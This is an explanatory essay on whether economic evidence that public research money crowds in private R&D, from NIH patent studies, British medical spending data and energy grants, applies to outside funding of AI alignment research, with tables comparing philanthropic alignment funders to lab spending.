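# Does evidence that public research money draws in private R&amp;D hold for AI alignment funding?

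## What is crowding in, and why ask about it for alignment funding?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find ways to check that they do. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), do some of this work themselves. Philanthropists and governments provide outside funding, meaning money for alignment research done outside the labs.

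A funder considering a $1 million alignment grant has to guess how the labs will respond, because their response affects how much research the grant adds. If the labs carry on as before, the grant adds $1 million of alignment research. If a lab drops a project of its own because the grantee is now doing it, the grant adds less, perhaps nothing. If the grantee's results open up questions that a lab decides to pursue with its own staff and computers, the grant adds more than $1 million of research.

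Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, but for ordinary firms rather than AI labs. Crowding in occurs when outside research money causes firms to do more research of their own than they otherwise would, and crowding out occurs when it causes them to do less. Outside research is a complement to a firm's own research if it makes that research more worth doing, and a substitute if it makes it less worth doing. *One in three NIH grants will lead to patents*, a trade-press article in BioWorld, gives the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which began as an obscure subfield of bacterial immunity and went on to generate investment, as an example of crowding in.

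The early evidence was mixed. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999), a survey of the statistical literature, begins with a 1957 study by the economists Blank and Stigler that compared firms with and without US government research contracts. Across 1,564 firms, those with contracts had fewer scientists on private research in proportion to their workforce, which looks like crowding out. When Blank and Stigler narrowed the comparison to manufacturers that did at least some research, the effect almost vanished, and among firms with more than 5,000 employees it reversed. Later studies of medical and energy research often report that public grants raise private innovation. This matters for alignment because, if the same held there, a funder with a budget far smaller than a lab's could draw some of the lab's money into alignment research as well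 as spending its own.

Crowding in is hard to measure because nobody observes what a firm would have done without the grant. Comparing private spending before and after a grant can mislead, because good news about a field attracts public and private money at the same time. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Gleevec, a leukaemia drug whose success may have led both government and industry to invest more in the study of cell signalling in cancer. Private research would then rise alongside public research even if neither influenced the other.

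### Spending, output and useful research

Claims about crowding in also differ in what they count. Some are about how much firms spend on research, and others are about private output, such as patents or new drugs. A funder of alignment research presumably cares about the total amount of useful research, whoever does it and whoever pays. These three measures can move in different directions.

Spending and actual research part company because most research money is salaries. David and Hall (2000), in *Heart of Darkness*, build a small model to show how. Suppose that the number of trained researchers, *L*, is fixed in the short run, with *L*<sub>P</sub> of them in private firms and *L*<sub>G</sub> on public money:

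*L* = *L*<sub>P</sub> + *L*<sub>G</sub>

The public budget *G* pays its researchers the going wage *w*, so *G* = *wL*<sub>G</sub>. Firms hire until the last researcher is worth exactly the wage, and the fewer researchers they have, the more the last one is worth. When *G* rises, the public side hires more people, all from private jobs, and the wage goes up. Private research shrinks, but private research spending, *wL*<sub>P</sub>, can still grow if the wage rises by a larger proportion than the private headcount falls.

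In an invented example, there are 100 researchers, each earning $200,000, and firms employ 90 of them at a cost of $18 million. Outside funders then expand and hire 5 researchers away from firms, and the competition raises salaries by 10%, to $220,000. Firms now spend $18.7 million on 85 researchers. An analyst who saw only the budgets would report crowding in, even though firms employ 5 fewer researchers than before.

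Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used US wage data to argue that the supply of research workers responds little to pay, so a significant fraction of any increase in government research spending goes into higher wages. David and Hall report his estimate that a 10% rise in federal research spending raised the pay of scientists and engineers by about 2.2% in the short run. They put that number into their model and calculated that private spending would rise with public spending as long as the government's share of research stayed below about 22%. But in the short-run model, the number of private researchers falls whatever the government's share. So where the outside funder is small, an increase in firms' research budgets is rather weak evidence that firms are doing more research. Over time, higher pay draws in students and immigrants,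 and the number of private researchers can then rise too.

Counting output avoids the wage problem, but a firm might have paid for the same research itself and obtained the same patent. Azoulay and colleagues studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of research, and counted private patents in two ways. They first counted patents that cite publications from NIH grants. A high count would mean that firms find the science useful, but it could not reveal crowding in either direction, because firms might have obtained those patents anyway. They therefore also counted all private patents related to an NIH research area, whether or not they cited NIH work. That total rose by 2.7 patents for each additional $10 million, whereas it would not have changed if public money had merely replaced private money.

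Counting how often the labs' papers cite grantees is a flawed way to gauge the influence of alignment grants, for the same reason that the NIH citation count is flawed. Even the better of the two counts doesn't measure spending, because a firm whose researchers have become more productive thanks to public science can patent more on the same budget.

Total useful research is the hardest of the three to measure. Suppose a lab drops a project because a university group has received a grant to do it. If the lab's researchers turn to another alignment problem, no alignment research is lost, and there may be a gain because the university group will probably publish its results. If they turn to making models more powerful, the grant has only replaced the lab's alignment research with the university's. An evaluator could tell the two cases apart from the lab's alignment spending, but only if the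 lab disclosed it, and still wouldn't know whether the new project was as useful as the old one.

David and Hall ask whether crowding out is necessarily bad. Firms racing for the same prize may duplicate each other's work, or pursue projects that profit mostly by taking a rival's customers, and society would lose little if they did less of this. But David and Hall are cautious, because the case for such waste rests far more on theory than on evidence, and governments cannot judge research precisely enough to crowd out only the wasteful projects.

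### How a firm decides what to spend

The standard model of a firm's research decision, which David and colleagues take from a 1976 paper by Howe and McFetridge, helps explain why the response can go either way. It treats research like any other investment. The firm lists the research projects open to it, estimates the rate of return on each and ranks them from best to worst. It also faces a cost of capital, the return that its money could earn elsewhere or that lenders and shareholders demand. It funds projects from the top of the list down and stops when the return on the next one no longer exceeds the cost of capital.

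The returns can shift with how easily the science yields innovations, how strong demand is in the firm's market, and how much of the profit from a result can be captured by whoever pays for it (appropriability). The cost of capital depends on taxes, subsidies and the state of financial markets, and it tends to rise as the firm uses up its retained earnings and has to borrow or sell shares.

Take an invented firm whose best project returns 30%, with the return dropping by 2 percentage points for each unit of money it spends. Capital costs 10% throughout. If *R* is the number of units spent, the firm stops where

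30 − 2*R* = 10

and so spends 10 units. Outside money now arrives in the field.

The most welcome effect of outside money is to produce knowledge that the firm can use. General principles, research tools and trained people all make the firm's own projects likelier to succeed or cheaper to carry out. These benefits are called spillovers when they go to people or firms that did not pay for the research. Suppose they add 4 points to the return on every project. The firm then stops where 34 − 2*R* = 10, at 12 units, so outside money has crowded in 2 units. David and Hall point out that a company sometimes needs to do its own research to understand and absorb other people's, so the prospect of useful public results can be a reason to start before those results exist.

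Outside researchers may instead finish the firm's projects before it does. The firm gains little profit from discovering what somebody else has just published, and even less if its competitors can read it too. A firm that foresees this may wait for the results. If duplication lowers the returns by 4 points, the condition becomes 26 − 2*R* = 10, and spending falls to 8.

Or the outside work may have no bearing on the firm's projects at all and still affect them, because it employs the same kind of people. Dearer researchers make every project harder to justify. If the firm responds by demanding a return of 12% before it will approve a project, it stops where 30 − 2*R* = 12, at 9 units. (David and colleagues enter this effect as a fall in returns, since a dearer project yields less on each dollar. Taking 2 points off the returns gives the same 9 units.)

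The funder's gain also depends on the size of the grant. Suppose the grant is 3 units. If the firm kept its own spending the same, total spending would rise from 10 units to 13. If the grant produces knowledge the firm can use, the total rises to 15. If it duplicates the firm's projects, the total rises only to 11, so the funder has paid for 3 units and added 1. This is partial crowding out, though a patient funder might still think the extra unit worth having. If researchers become more expensive, the total rises to 12, but each unit buys less work than before.

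In practice, these effects occur together. If the firm gains the 4 points from new knowledge, loses the 4 to duplication and faces a hurdle of 12%, it again spends 9 units. Comparing its budget before and after would show a small negative effect, but not the two larger effects that cancelled out. David and colleagues make a similar criticism of the literature they survey, most of which estimates the net effect without trying to separate the forces behind it.

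How much the firm increases its spending also depends on its available projects and its ability to raise money. If returns started at 20% and fell by only 1 point per unit, the firm would still spend 10 units at first, but 4 extra points of return would now raise its spending to 14, because it has many more projects with returns just too low to fund. A firm that could not raise any more money would stay at 10, however useful the outside knowledge was.

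*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found such opposing effects in real data. It divided American public science into knowledge, trained people and inventions. To estimate the causal effect of each, it used changes in federal research budgets that came from the political make-up of congressional subcommittees, which has no obvious connection to how promising a line of research is. People trained at universities fostered innovation in firms. University inventions displaced corporate inventions and reduced firms' demand for their own research, perhaps because start-ups brought the university inventions to market in competition with those firms. Firms responded little or not at all to abstract advances in knowledge. Two grant programmes of the same size could therefore have opposite effects on the same firms, if one mostly trained students and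 the other mostly produced finished inventions.

### When a finding transfers

Economists use the term external validity for whether a finding from one setting transfers to another. Suppose outside research adds 4 points to returns in one industry and subtracts 4 in another. Firms in both industries could follow the same rule as the invented firm, yet an estimate from one industry would have the wrong sign for the other. A finding transfers only if the channels that produced it also operate in the new setting, with similar strength.

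The older literature supports this. Of the 33 results that David and colleagues tabulate, 11 report that public research money on balance displaced private money. One paper in their survey concludes that public money crowds out private investment one for one, and another concludes that it stimulates private investment one for one. Both might be right, since they used different data. David and colleagues doubt that any universal relationship exists, and they think it more useful to work out when displacement predominates than to look for an average.

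The studies disagree partly because they were done at different levels. Of the 19 studies of single firms or parts of firms, 9 found displacement, compared with 2 of the 14 studies of whole industries or countries. Wages probably explain some of the gap. When government spending raises the pay of every researcher in a country, the national total for private research spending rises too, as in the example of the 100 researchers. Promising science also draws public and private money into the same industries, which makes the two look like complements in aggregate data.

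Most of the surveyed work also differs from alignment funding in that it concerns money governments paid to firms themselves, chiefly under contract. Such money can introduce a firm to new techniques, pay for laboratories it later uses for its own projects, or signal that the government will buy the product. Outside funding for alignment, by definition, pays for work done outside the labs, so they get none of these benefits directly, though they can still gain from published results, tools and trained people. David and colleagues could find only two statistical studies of how publicly funded research at non-profit institutions affects manufacturers' own research. The later work on NIH grants is a closer match in this respect than most of the 33 results, though it differs from AI in other ways.

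The relative size of outside grants is an obvious condition to check. Grants can be compared with a lab's total spending or with its much smaller spending on alignment, and people often confuse the two. In David and Hall's long-run model, public money is more likely to increase real private research when the public sector is small, when the supply of researchers responds readily to pay, and when public research substantially raises private productivity.

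Appropriability is another condition, because a lab has a commercial reason to build on outside results only if it gains by doing so. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) studied some 800,000 corporate publications and the patents that cite them. They found that firms did more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when their rivals used it. A lab may not be able to profit from a method for making models safer, even if the method works.

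It also matters whether labs cut their own alignment work in response to outside work, and whether outsiders can do work that a lab would want to build on. Outsiders' ability to do such work depends on computing power and on model access, meaning what a researcher is allowed to do with a model, from sending it prompts to reading and changing its weights (the numerical values that training produces). Speed matters too, because a student takes years to train and a discovery can take years to reach a product. A channel that worked well in medicine could therefore work in AI but deliver its benefit too late.

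## What did the medical and energy studies find?

The most convincing study of public research money and private innovation, by Azoulay and colleagues, relies on a quirk in how the NIH ranks grant applications. Using data on 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005, they estimated that each additional $10 million led to 2.7 more private patents. The standard error is about 1.4, so the true number could be much smaller or larger. Other medical studies measured company spending, which is closer to the meaning of crowding in, but they had no such quirk to exploit. Studies of energy research cover a wider range of recipients, including small companies and doctoral students, and one found that some firms doing more climate research did less research of other kinds.

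### Chance funding and private patents

At the NIH, about 180 standing committees of scientists judge applications, but separate institutes hold the money. Each committee covers a scientific topic, such as cell signalling, and sees applications concerning many diseases. Most institutes deal with a disease or a part of the body, as the National Cancer Institute does. Azoulay and colleagues therefore defined a research area as one disease, studied with one kind of science, in one year. Work on cell signalling in cancer in 1995 would be one area, and their data contain 14,085 of them.

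Comparing well-funded areas with poorly funded ones would run into the Gleevec problem, in which good news attracts public and private money together. The study partly addressed this with statistics, by allowing for lasting differences between areas and for anything that affected a whole disease or a whole science in a given year. If cancer became a greater public concern, or DNA sequencing made all of genetics more productive, that would not distort the estimated effect of grants. But a breakthrough specific to cell signalling in cancer could still make reviewers more generous to that area and companies more willing to invest in it.

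The ranking quirk deals with this remaining problem. Each committee ranks its applications against one another, and each institute has to fund applications in rank order until its budget runs out. An application that one committee ranked fifth therefore competes on roughly equal terms with another committee's fifth, even if the two committees had very different pools of applicants. Near an institute's cut-off, a research area can gain or lose a grant for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its proposals.

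Azoulay and colleagues give a simplified example in which every grant is worth $2 million. Of the ten applications closest to the cancer institute's cut-off, five concern cell signalling and five concern tumour physiology. If only luck mattered this close to the line, each area would expect half of its five applications to succeed, for an expected $5 million. The institute in fact funds two applications on cell signalling and three on tumour physiology. Cell signalling receives $4 million, a "windfall" of minus $1 million, and tumour physiology receives $6 million, a windfall of plus $1 million. In general,

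windfall = *F* − (*n* / 2) × *g*

where *F* is what an area received for its applications near the cut-off, *n* is the number of those applications and *g* is the average size of a grant.

In the real data, "near" meant within 25 applications of the cut-off on either side, at institutes that typically receive 750 applications a year. An extra $1 of windfall raised an area's total funding by about $1.10. The study then related private patents to only the part of an area's funding that the windfalls could explain, and controlled for reviewers' scores and ranks.

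Several checks suggest that the windfalls were close to random. An area's windfall in the year before or after did not predict its funding, whereas windfalls that reflected excitement about a field would tend to persist. Areas with large windfalls did not receive more money for applications that were well clear of the cut-off. Among the grants that were only just funded, those with a better rank did not produce significantly more publications or patents.

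### What the patent counts can show

To test for crowding out, Azoulay and colleagues counted all related private patents, whether or not they cited NIH-funded work. They started with the publications that each area's grants had supported, then used a National Library of Medicine keyword measure to find similar publications, regardless of funder. The count included every private patent that cited any publication in this wider set.

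The windfall estimates were 2.3 more patents citing NIH research and 2.7 more related patents, so related patents increased by at least as much as patents citing NIH research. If NIH money had just replaced private money, patents citing NIH research could have increased while the number of related patents stayed the same.

The estimate of 2.7 is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from its standard error runs from roughly zero to 5.3. By the usual standard, the windfalls alone don't quite rule out complete displacement. They provide even less evidence against partial displacement, because the difference between 2.3 and 2.7 is tiny compared with the margin of error. The study's other method used all the variation in funding that remained after the statistical controls, and gave 3.2 more related patents with a standard error of about 0.4.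 That estimate is much more precise, but it assumes that the NIH didn't direct more money to the more promising research within areas. The two methods have different weaknesses but give similar answers, which supports a positive effect better than either estimate alone.

Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that total private patenting could rise even while private investment falls. People who trained on NIH grants might take jobs in companies and make those companies more inventive. NIH findings might also show which lines of research are hopeless, so that companies waste less money on them. An alignment funder might be happy with the equivalent, a lab that solves more alignment problems with the same team, but it would be wrong to promise the funder that the lab's alignment budget will grow.

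The comparison between areas would also miss costs that rose in every area at once, as they would if a growing NIH raised the pay of all biologists. Companies might also move their research towards areas with windfalls and away from the rest, but the study found no sign that more NIH money in one area went with lower private investment in others.

More than half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted, so an evaluation of only the intended disease would have missed most of the benefit. Companies with more than 500 employees produced most of the extra patents, but small companies responded just as strongly in proportion to their size. The grant holders' own patents accounted for only a small part of the effect. This suggests that companies gained mainly from publications and people, rather than from inventions that universities had patented and licensed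 to them.

The NIH study does not separate the effect of publications from the effect of trained people. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues separated the two for American public science in general and found that trained people helped companies, while abstract knowledge did little. The NIH results are compatible with that finding, since a company patent can count as related to NIH research simply because the company hired an NIH-trained scientist.

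Most patents are worth little, so 2.7 extra patents may be a small return on $10 million. Only 0.08 extra patents per $10 million concerned drugs that had reached late-stage clinical trials or the market. But a few successful drugs earn enormous sums, and by one rough calculation each NIH dollar led to $2.34 in drug sales. Azoulay and colleagues don't turn this into a rate of return because it depends on guesses about how much of a drug's value to credit to each of its patents. Sales also differ from profits and are an even poorer measure of health benefits.

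### What drug companies spend

Toole (2007), in *Does Public Scientific Research Complement Private Investment in Research and Development*, looked at company budgets directly. His data cover seven classes of medicine over 18 years, and the public money in them went mainly to universities and non-profit institutions. He used a distributed lag model, which explains a company's or industry's spending in one year by public spending in that year and in a series of earlier years:

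*R*<sub>t</sub> = *a* + *b*<sub>0</sub>*G*<sub>t</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*G*<sub>t−1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*G*<sub>t−2</sub> + …

Here *R* is industry research spending, *G* is public research spending, and each *b* is the response of *R* to *G* from a particular year. The sum of the *b*s is the total response to a lasting $1 increase in *G*.

Toole (2007) concluded that public basic and clinical research both stimulate industry investment. The working-paper version, *Does Public Scientific Research Complement Industry R&D Investment?* (Toole, 2005), estimated that an extra dollar of public basic research brought $8.38 of industry investment after eight years, and an extra dollar of public clinical research brought $2.35 over three years. Toole attributes the difference to how relevant each kind of research is to companies and how much scientific and commercial uncertainty surrounds it.

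There are good reasons to be cautious about the $8.38 estimate, which would mean that public science has a very large effect on private budgets. The model assumes that public spending is unaffected by companies or by the scientific news they read. Without something like the NIH windfalls, a promising decade in cancer research would raise both public and private budgets and look like a very large effect of one on the other. Sussex, Feng and colleagues (2016) report in *Quantifying the economic impact of government and charity funding of medical research* that Toole acknowledged this limitation. They also point out that he assumed effects followed a smooth curve and lasted up to eight years, without fully explaining why he stopped at eight. A different choice could have changed the total substantially. The model also measures private R&D in money, so the estimate would include any rise in researchers'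 pay.

Toole also had doubts about applying his findings to other fields. According to SSTI, an American organisation that reports on science and technology policy, he warned in an earlier version of his research that the unique structure of drug development makes this difficult.

OHE's *Complementarity of public and charitable research with respect to private research spending* (2009), from a British health economics institute, used two US studies to suggest that an extra £1 of public medical research in Britain could lead drug companies to spend £2.20 to £5.10 more. Using British data, Sussex and colleagues estimated a much lower range, £0.83 to £1.07.

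### Government and charity money in Britain

The British study is the closest precedent for philanthropic funding of alignment, because it separates charity spending from government spending. Sussex and colleagues compiled data on research spending by government, charities and drug companies from 1982 to 2012, split into nine disease areas and a category for everything else. The charities included the Wellcome Trust (a large medical foundation) and the members of the Association of Medical Research Charities. The researchers used global drug sales in each area to measure how attractive the market was.

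Spending of all three kinds rose over the period, and any two series that rise for thirty years will look related. Sussex and colleagues dealt with this by using a vector error correction model. It looks for a stable long-run relationship between series that otherwise drift, and then estimates how each one moves when that relationship is out of balance. If *P* is private research spending, *G* is government and charity spending combined and *S* is drug sales, the long-run relationship they found was

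ln *P* = 2.55 + 0.81 ln *G* − 0.12 ln *S*

Because the equation uses logarithms, its coefficients are elasticities, so 1% more public spending went with 0.81% more private spending (standard error 0.14). The effect of sales was indistinguishable from zero. When private spending in a disease area fell below the level the equation implied, it closed about a tenth of the gap the following year. Public spending also moved to close the gap, but only about a fifth as strongly.

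Multiplying the elasticity of 0.81 by the ratio of private to public spending converts it into pounds. In 2012 drug companies spent £4.21 billion on research in Britain, while government and charities spent £3.43 billion. An extra £1 of public money was therefore associated with 0.81 × 4.21 / 3.43 = £0.99 of private money. The published range of £0.83 to £1.07 comes from using different years for the ratio and from a version of the model that allowed for a jump in public spending in 1993 and gave an elasticity of 0.68.

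For charities alone the elasticity was 0.21. In 2012 charities spent £1.22 billion and companies £4.21 billion, so an extra £1 from charities was associated with 0.21 × 4.21 / 1.22 = £0.72 from companies, or £0.94 at the average ratio for 1982 to 2008. The corresponding amounts for government were £1.26 and £1.24. Taken at face value, the charity figures imply that companies would add £720,000 to £940,000 if a philanthropist gave £1 million to medical research, but the standard error on the charity elasticity is 0.09, which alone gives the 2012 figure a range of about £0.10 to £1.30 per extra £1.

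The calculation can mislead when applied to another field because it divides by the funder's own budget. A funder half as large with the same elasticity would seem to draw in twice as much private R&D for each pound. The British data don't show that the elasticity would stay the same for a funder that was tiny compared with the companies it hoped to influence.

The spending data are rough estimates. No one publishes British drug companies' research spending by disease, so Sussex and colleagues divided the total according to each disease's share of the industry-authored papers published four years later. Research managers from four drug companies regarded this as the least bad option. The study divided much of the government money in a similar way, using papers without industry authors. If researchers both inside and outside industry began to publish more about a disease, both estimates would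 rise even if nobody had changed their spending. For most disease areas, the charity figures for years before the early 1990s are extrapolated from later years.

The four-year delay was also a choice. It gave the best fit, but other delays gave elasticities from 0.38 to 1.12. The disease areas also had too few observations to be studied separately, so the model assumes the same relationship between public and private money in cancer as in skin disease.

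Sussex and colleagues found that past public spending helped to predict private spending, and that past private spending helped to predict public spending. They conclude that causation may run in both directions, and that a cautious reader should speak of a positive association. For example, a charity might give more to a field because companies have become active in it. Companies may also have agreed to match money from charities or government. The extra private spending would then be real, but a grant without such an agreement might not have the same effect.

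The American estimates are mostly higher than the British one. Sussex and colleagues report Toole's results as elasticities of 1.69 for basic research and 0.40 for clinical research, which average to about 1.05 if half of public money goes to each. They also report an older American estimate of 2.5, by Ward and Dranove, from data for 1966 to 1988. Sussex and colleagues suggest that the British figure is lower because Britain has a smaller and more open economy, so more of the benefit from its public science goes to companies in other countries. Differences in method could also explain some of the gap. There is no single medical estimate to apply to another field, though all of these studies point to a positive relationship.

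### Small energy companies and their neighbours

Energy research resembles alignment research, and differs from drug research, in that much of the benefit of a cleaner technology goes to people who never buy it. A company may therefore have little reason to pursue such a technology without regulation or subsidy.

The US Department of Energy gives research grants to small companies, and some states add their own money. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, used differences between these state matching policies to estimate the effect of the grants. Two companies with equally good projects may receive different amounts of money because they are in different states. As long as a state's policy is unrelated to the promise of a particular technology, the extra money works rather like an NIH windfall.

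Myers and Lanahan found that for every patent grant recipients produced, others produced three more because of spillovers. About 60% of these spillovers occurred within the United States, and many were in technologies quite different from the ones the grants targeted. They did not rely on citations or other records to connect the patents to the grants, which matters because a company may learn from a neighbour without citing it. As in the NIH study, a funder looking only at the grantees' own field would have seen a small part of the effect.

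The three-to-one ratio compares patents by others with patents by recipients, so it does not mean that each grant leads to three patents, or that each public dollar draws in three private ones. Like the NIH estimate, it measures output, not spending. The money also went to companies that could hope to sell something. A small energy company is an outsider to a large one, much as a grant-funded alignment group is to a frontier lab. But a university group or a non-profit that publishes everything has different incentives, and its results may spread more easily or be further from anything a company could use.

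Energy grants can also work by training people. Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues studied how Department of Energy money affects the number of new researchers, and reported preliminary results in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?* (2025). They note that earlier work, including a 2017 paper by Howell on energy, looked at specific programmes, which typically targeted companies. But 40% to 60% of the department's research funding goes to higher education.

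Dugoua and colleagues get their chance variation from politics. Each year the department asks Congress for a sum for each technology, and Congress usually grants a different one. The gap may reflect the skill of the department's leaders, the local interests of a committee member or a squeeze on some other part of the budget. For 2011, Congress decided to fund a fossil fuel programme that the department had not proposed. The researchers predicted what Congress would grant from the request and the political situation, and treated any difference between the prediction and the actual grant as chance. The method depends on Congress not knowing more than the department about which technologies are about to succeed.

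A 10% increase in the accumulated funding for a technology led to roughly 2% to 4% more doctoral dissertations about it, and about the same percentage increase in patents. Each additional dissertation took $3 million to $6 million in funding. The results support the first step of the training channel, from public money to new researchers. They give weaker support for the next step, from researchers to company research. Technologies with more past dissertations have more patents, but that is a correlation, and the patent count doesn't show where the graduates went to work.

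New researchers would also ease the wage problem Goolsbee describes, because companies could expand without hiring people away from each other or from universities.

### Research that firms gave up

Popp and Newell (2009), in *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, found crowding out, but mostly in the sense that firms doing more climate research did less of other research. Those firms might have been responding to energy prices, regulation or anything else, with no grant involved. Most of this crowding out therefore does not show that public money displaces private research, although readers sometimes take the energy literature that way.

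Whether climate research displaces other research matters for climate policy, and economic models differ on this point. The economist William Nordhaus assumed in one model that the supply of researchers was fixed, so every new climate researcher had to leave another field. Encouraging climate innovation brought little benefit in that model. The effect was stronger in another model, which was built on the assumption that energy research and other research reinforce each other. There was little data to show which assumption was right.

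Popp and Newell first studied whole industries, using US survey data from 1973 onwards. In industries that do almost no energy research, total research spending did not measurably change when energy research increased elsewhere in the economy, so energy research did not seem to draw money away from unrelated industries such as food. For industries where energy was at least 5% of research, they reasoned that each new dollar of energy research should raise the industry's total by a dollar if it displaced nothing. The data did not fit that prediction, which suggests displacement within those industries. However, the test is too demanding, because their equation uses energy research across the whole economy, and a new dollar of it cannot appear in full in several industries at once. Popp and Newell are also less certain of this part of their results, and they went on to study individual firms.

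For this they linked patent records to company accounts. Among alternative-energy firms, an increase in alternative-energy patents went with a decrease in other patents. Among carmakers they found no evidence of such a trade-off. A summary that reports only "crowding out in energy" would be wrong about carmakers and would suggest that government money was the cause.

The displacement has at least two possible explanations. A firm that cannot raise more money has to take the budget for a new project from an old one, and earlier research suggests that small firms are more likely to be in this position. Or a firm may have plenty of money but shift it away from projects that have become less profitable. Popp and Newell give the example of a carmaker that designs fewer large, fuel-hungry vehicles and more hybrids when fuel becomes expensive, a change that climate policymakers might want.

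They also used citations to compare the value of the research gained and lost. Other inventors cited firms' alternative-energy patents more often, and across a wider range of technologies, than the same firms' other patents, which suggests that they were more valuable to society. But the alternative-energy patents did not appear to be more valuable than the patents most likely to have been displaced.

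The same question would arise if outside grants persuaded a lab to expand its alignment research. The lab might pay for the expansion with new money, by cutting work on more powerful models, or by cutting another safety project. An observer who saw only the growth in alignment research would count all three as crowding in, though a funder would value them very differently.

One result in Popp and Newell does concern public money. In the energy-intensive industries, companies spent slightly less of their own money on research when federal funding for company research was higher, and the effect was statistically significant. This result fits the older studies of government contracts better than the NIH studies, since companies received the money and could have used it for research they would otherwise have paid for. It therefore provides little evidence about grants to outsiders.

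None of the studies measures how company spending responded to chance variation in funding for researchers outside industry. The NIH windfall study has no data on company spending, and the studies of drug company budgets lack chance variation in the funding.

| Study | Who received the money | Outcome measured | Channel it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues | Researchers with NIH grants | Private patents in related areas | Published knowledge and trained people make companies more inventive; the study cannot separate the two |
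| Toole | Mainly universities and non-profits, from the NIH | Drug companies' research spending | Public science makes companies' own projects more worth funding |
| Sussex and colleagues | Medical researchers in Britain, from government and charities | Drug companies' research spending in Britain | The same, though matching agreements or reverse causation could explain part of it |
| Myers and Lanahan | Small energy companies | Patents by recipients and by others | Spillovers to other inventors, often in different technologies |
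| Dugoua and colleagues | Energy research programmes, with about half of the money going to higher education | Doctoral dissertations and patents | Training of new researchers |
| Popp and Newell | No grant recipients in the main analysis, which follows companies' own climate research | Industries' research spending and firms' other patents | Displacement between projects inside a firm |

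## How large is outside funding beside lab spending, and does the ratio matter?

The medical evidence comes from a field with a very large public funder. In 2008 the NIH paid for 28% of US medical research. Drug, biotech and device companies paid for 59%, and foundations for 4%. For every dollar that companies spent, the NIH spent about 47 cents and foundations about 7. Charities have a larger role in Britain, where they provided about 16% of the combined spending by charities, government and companies in 2012, according to Sussex and colleagues. The energy studies mostly concern a government department.

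Philanthropists provide most of the disclosed outside funding for alignment, and governments provide little. A $1 billion grant programme would be 2% of a hypothetical $50 billion lab budget, but it could equal everything the lab spends on alignment.

### What outside funders give

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest outside funder. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it says it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. These sums cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people), so only part goes to alignment research.

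Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest last updated on 1 November, gives figures for a dozen other funders. Adding up the figures would count some money twice, because some funders pass on each other's money. The table leaves out BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Coefficient supports, and Manifund's own platform, which other funders use to make grants. The table uses Coefficient's own total for 2025, not the higher total of $409 million that Manifund got by adding up the public lists of two Coefficient funds.

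| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | $1,000m | Commitments, some covering several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate; the foundation was finalising over $130m in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | An upper limit that also covers other causes, such as animal welfare |
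| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100m | A plan; Astralis had raised over $60m by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Recommended grants, mostly but not all about AI |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Expected total for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences, GTR AI Safety Fund and Transformative AI Fund | $11m | $34m | Estimates |

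The total is about $500 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Some money may still be counted twice. Longview, for example, mostly advises donors, and their gifts could also be listed under the funds that received them. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, but that money is counted twice only if Coefficient includes it in its own total.

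The larger uncertainty is how much of the $1.8 billion will arrive. The OpenAI Foundation, Longview and Macroscopic account for $550 million of it, and their figures are the least firm. Without these three, the 2026 total is about $1.3 billion. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November. It also owns a large stake in OpenAI, which makes it an unusual outside funder.

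Commitments can also take years to be spent. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an alignment group, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Comparing the whole of such a grant with one year of a lab's budget overstates outside funding. Public grant lists understate it. The list for Coefficient's main AI fund showed $240.6 million for 2026 by the time of Manifund's update, but it omitted the Redwood grant and $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation.

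The table also leaves out government funding. The UK AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund for alignment research worth over £27 million, but some of that money comes from Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which are already in the table, and some from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the United States, two federal research agencies jointly offer universities awards of about $1.5 million each. Adding these sums would barely change the total.

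Philanthropic money could grow quickly. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders intends to sell about $250 million of shares when the company goes public, and that they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares eventually. The planned sales come to about $1.75 billion, roughly the table's total for 2026. But the pledges have no deadline, and none of the money is reserved for alignment.

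### What the labs spend

Anthropic's accounts are the most detailed, because it published the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October. Tom's Hardware used the prospectus to break down the company's compute spending for the first half of 2026 in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers and at most $640 million on free access. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, or about $11.9 billion a year at the same rate, excluding researchers' pay.

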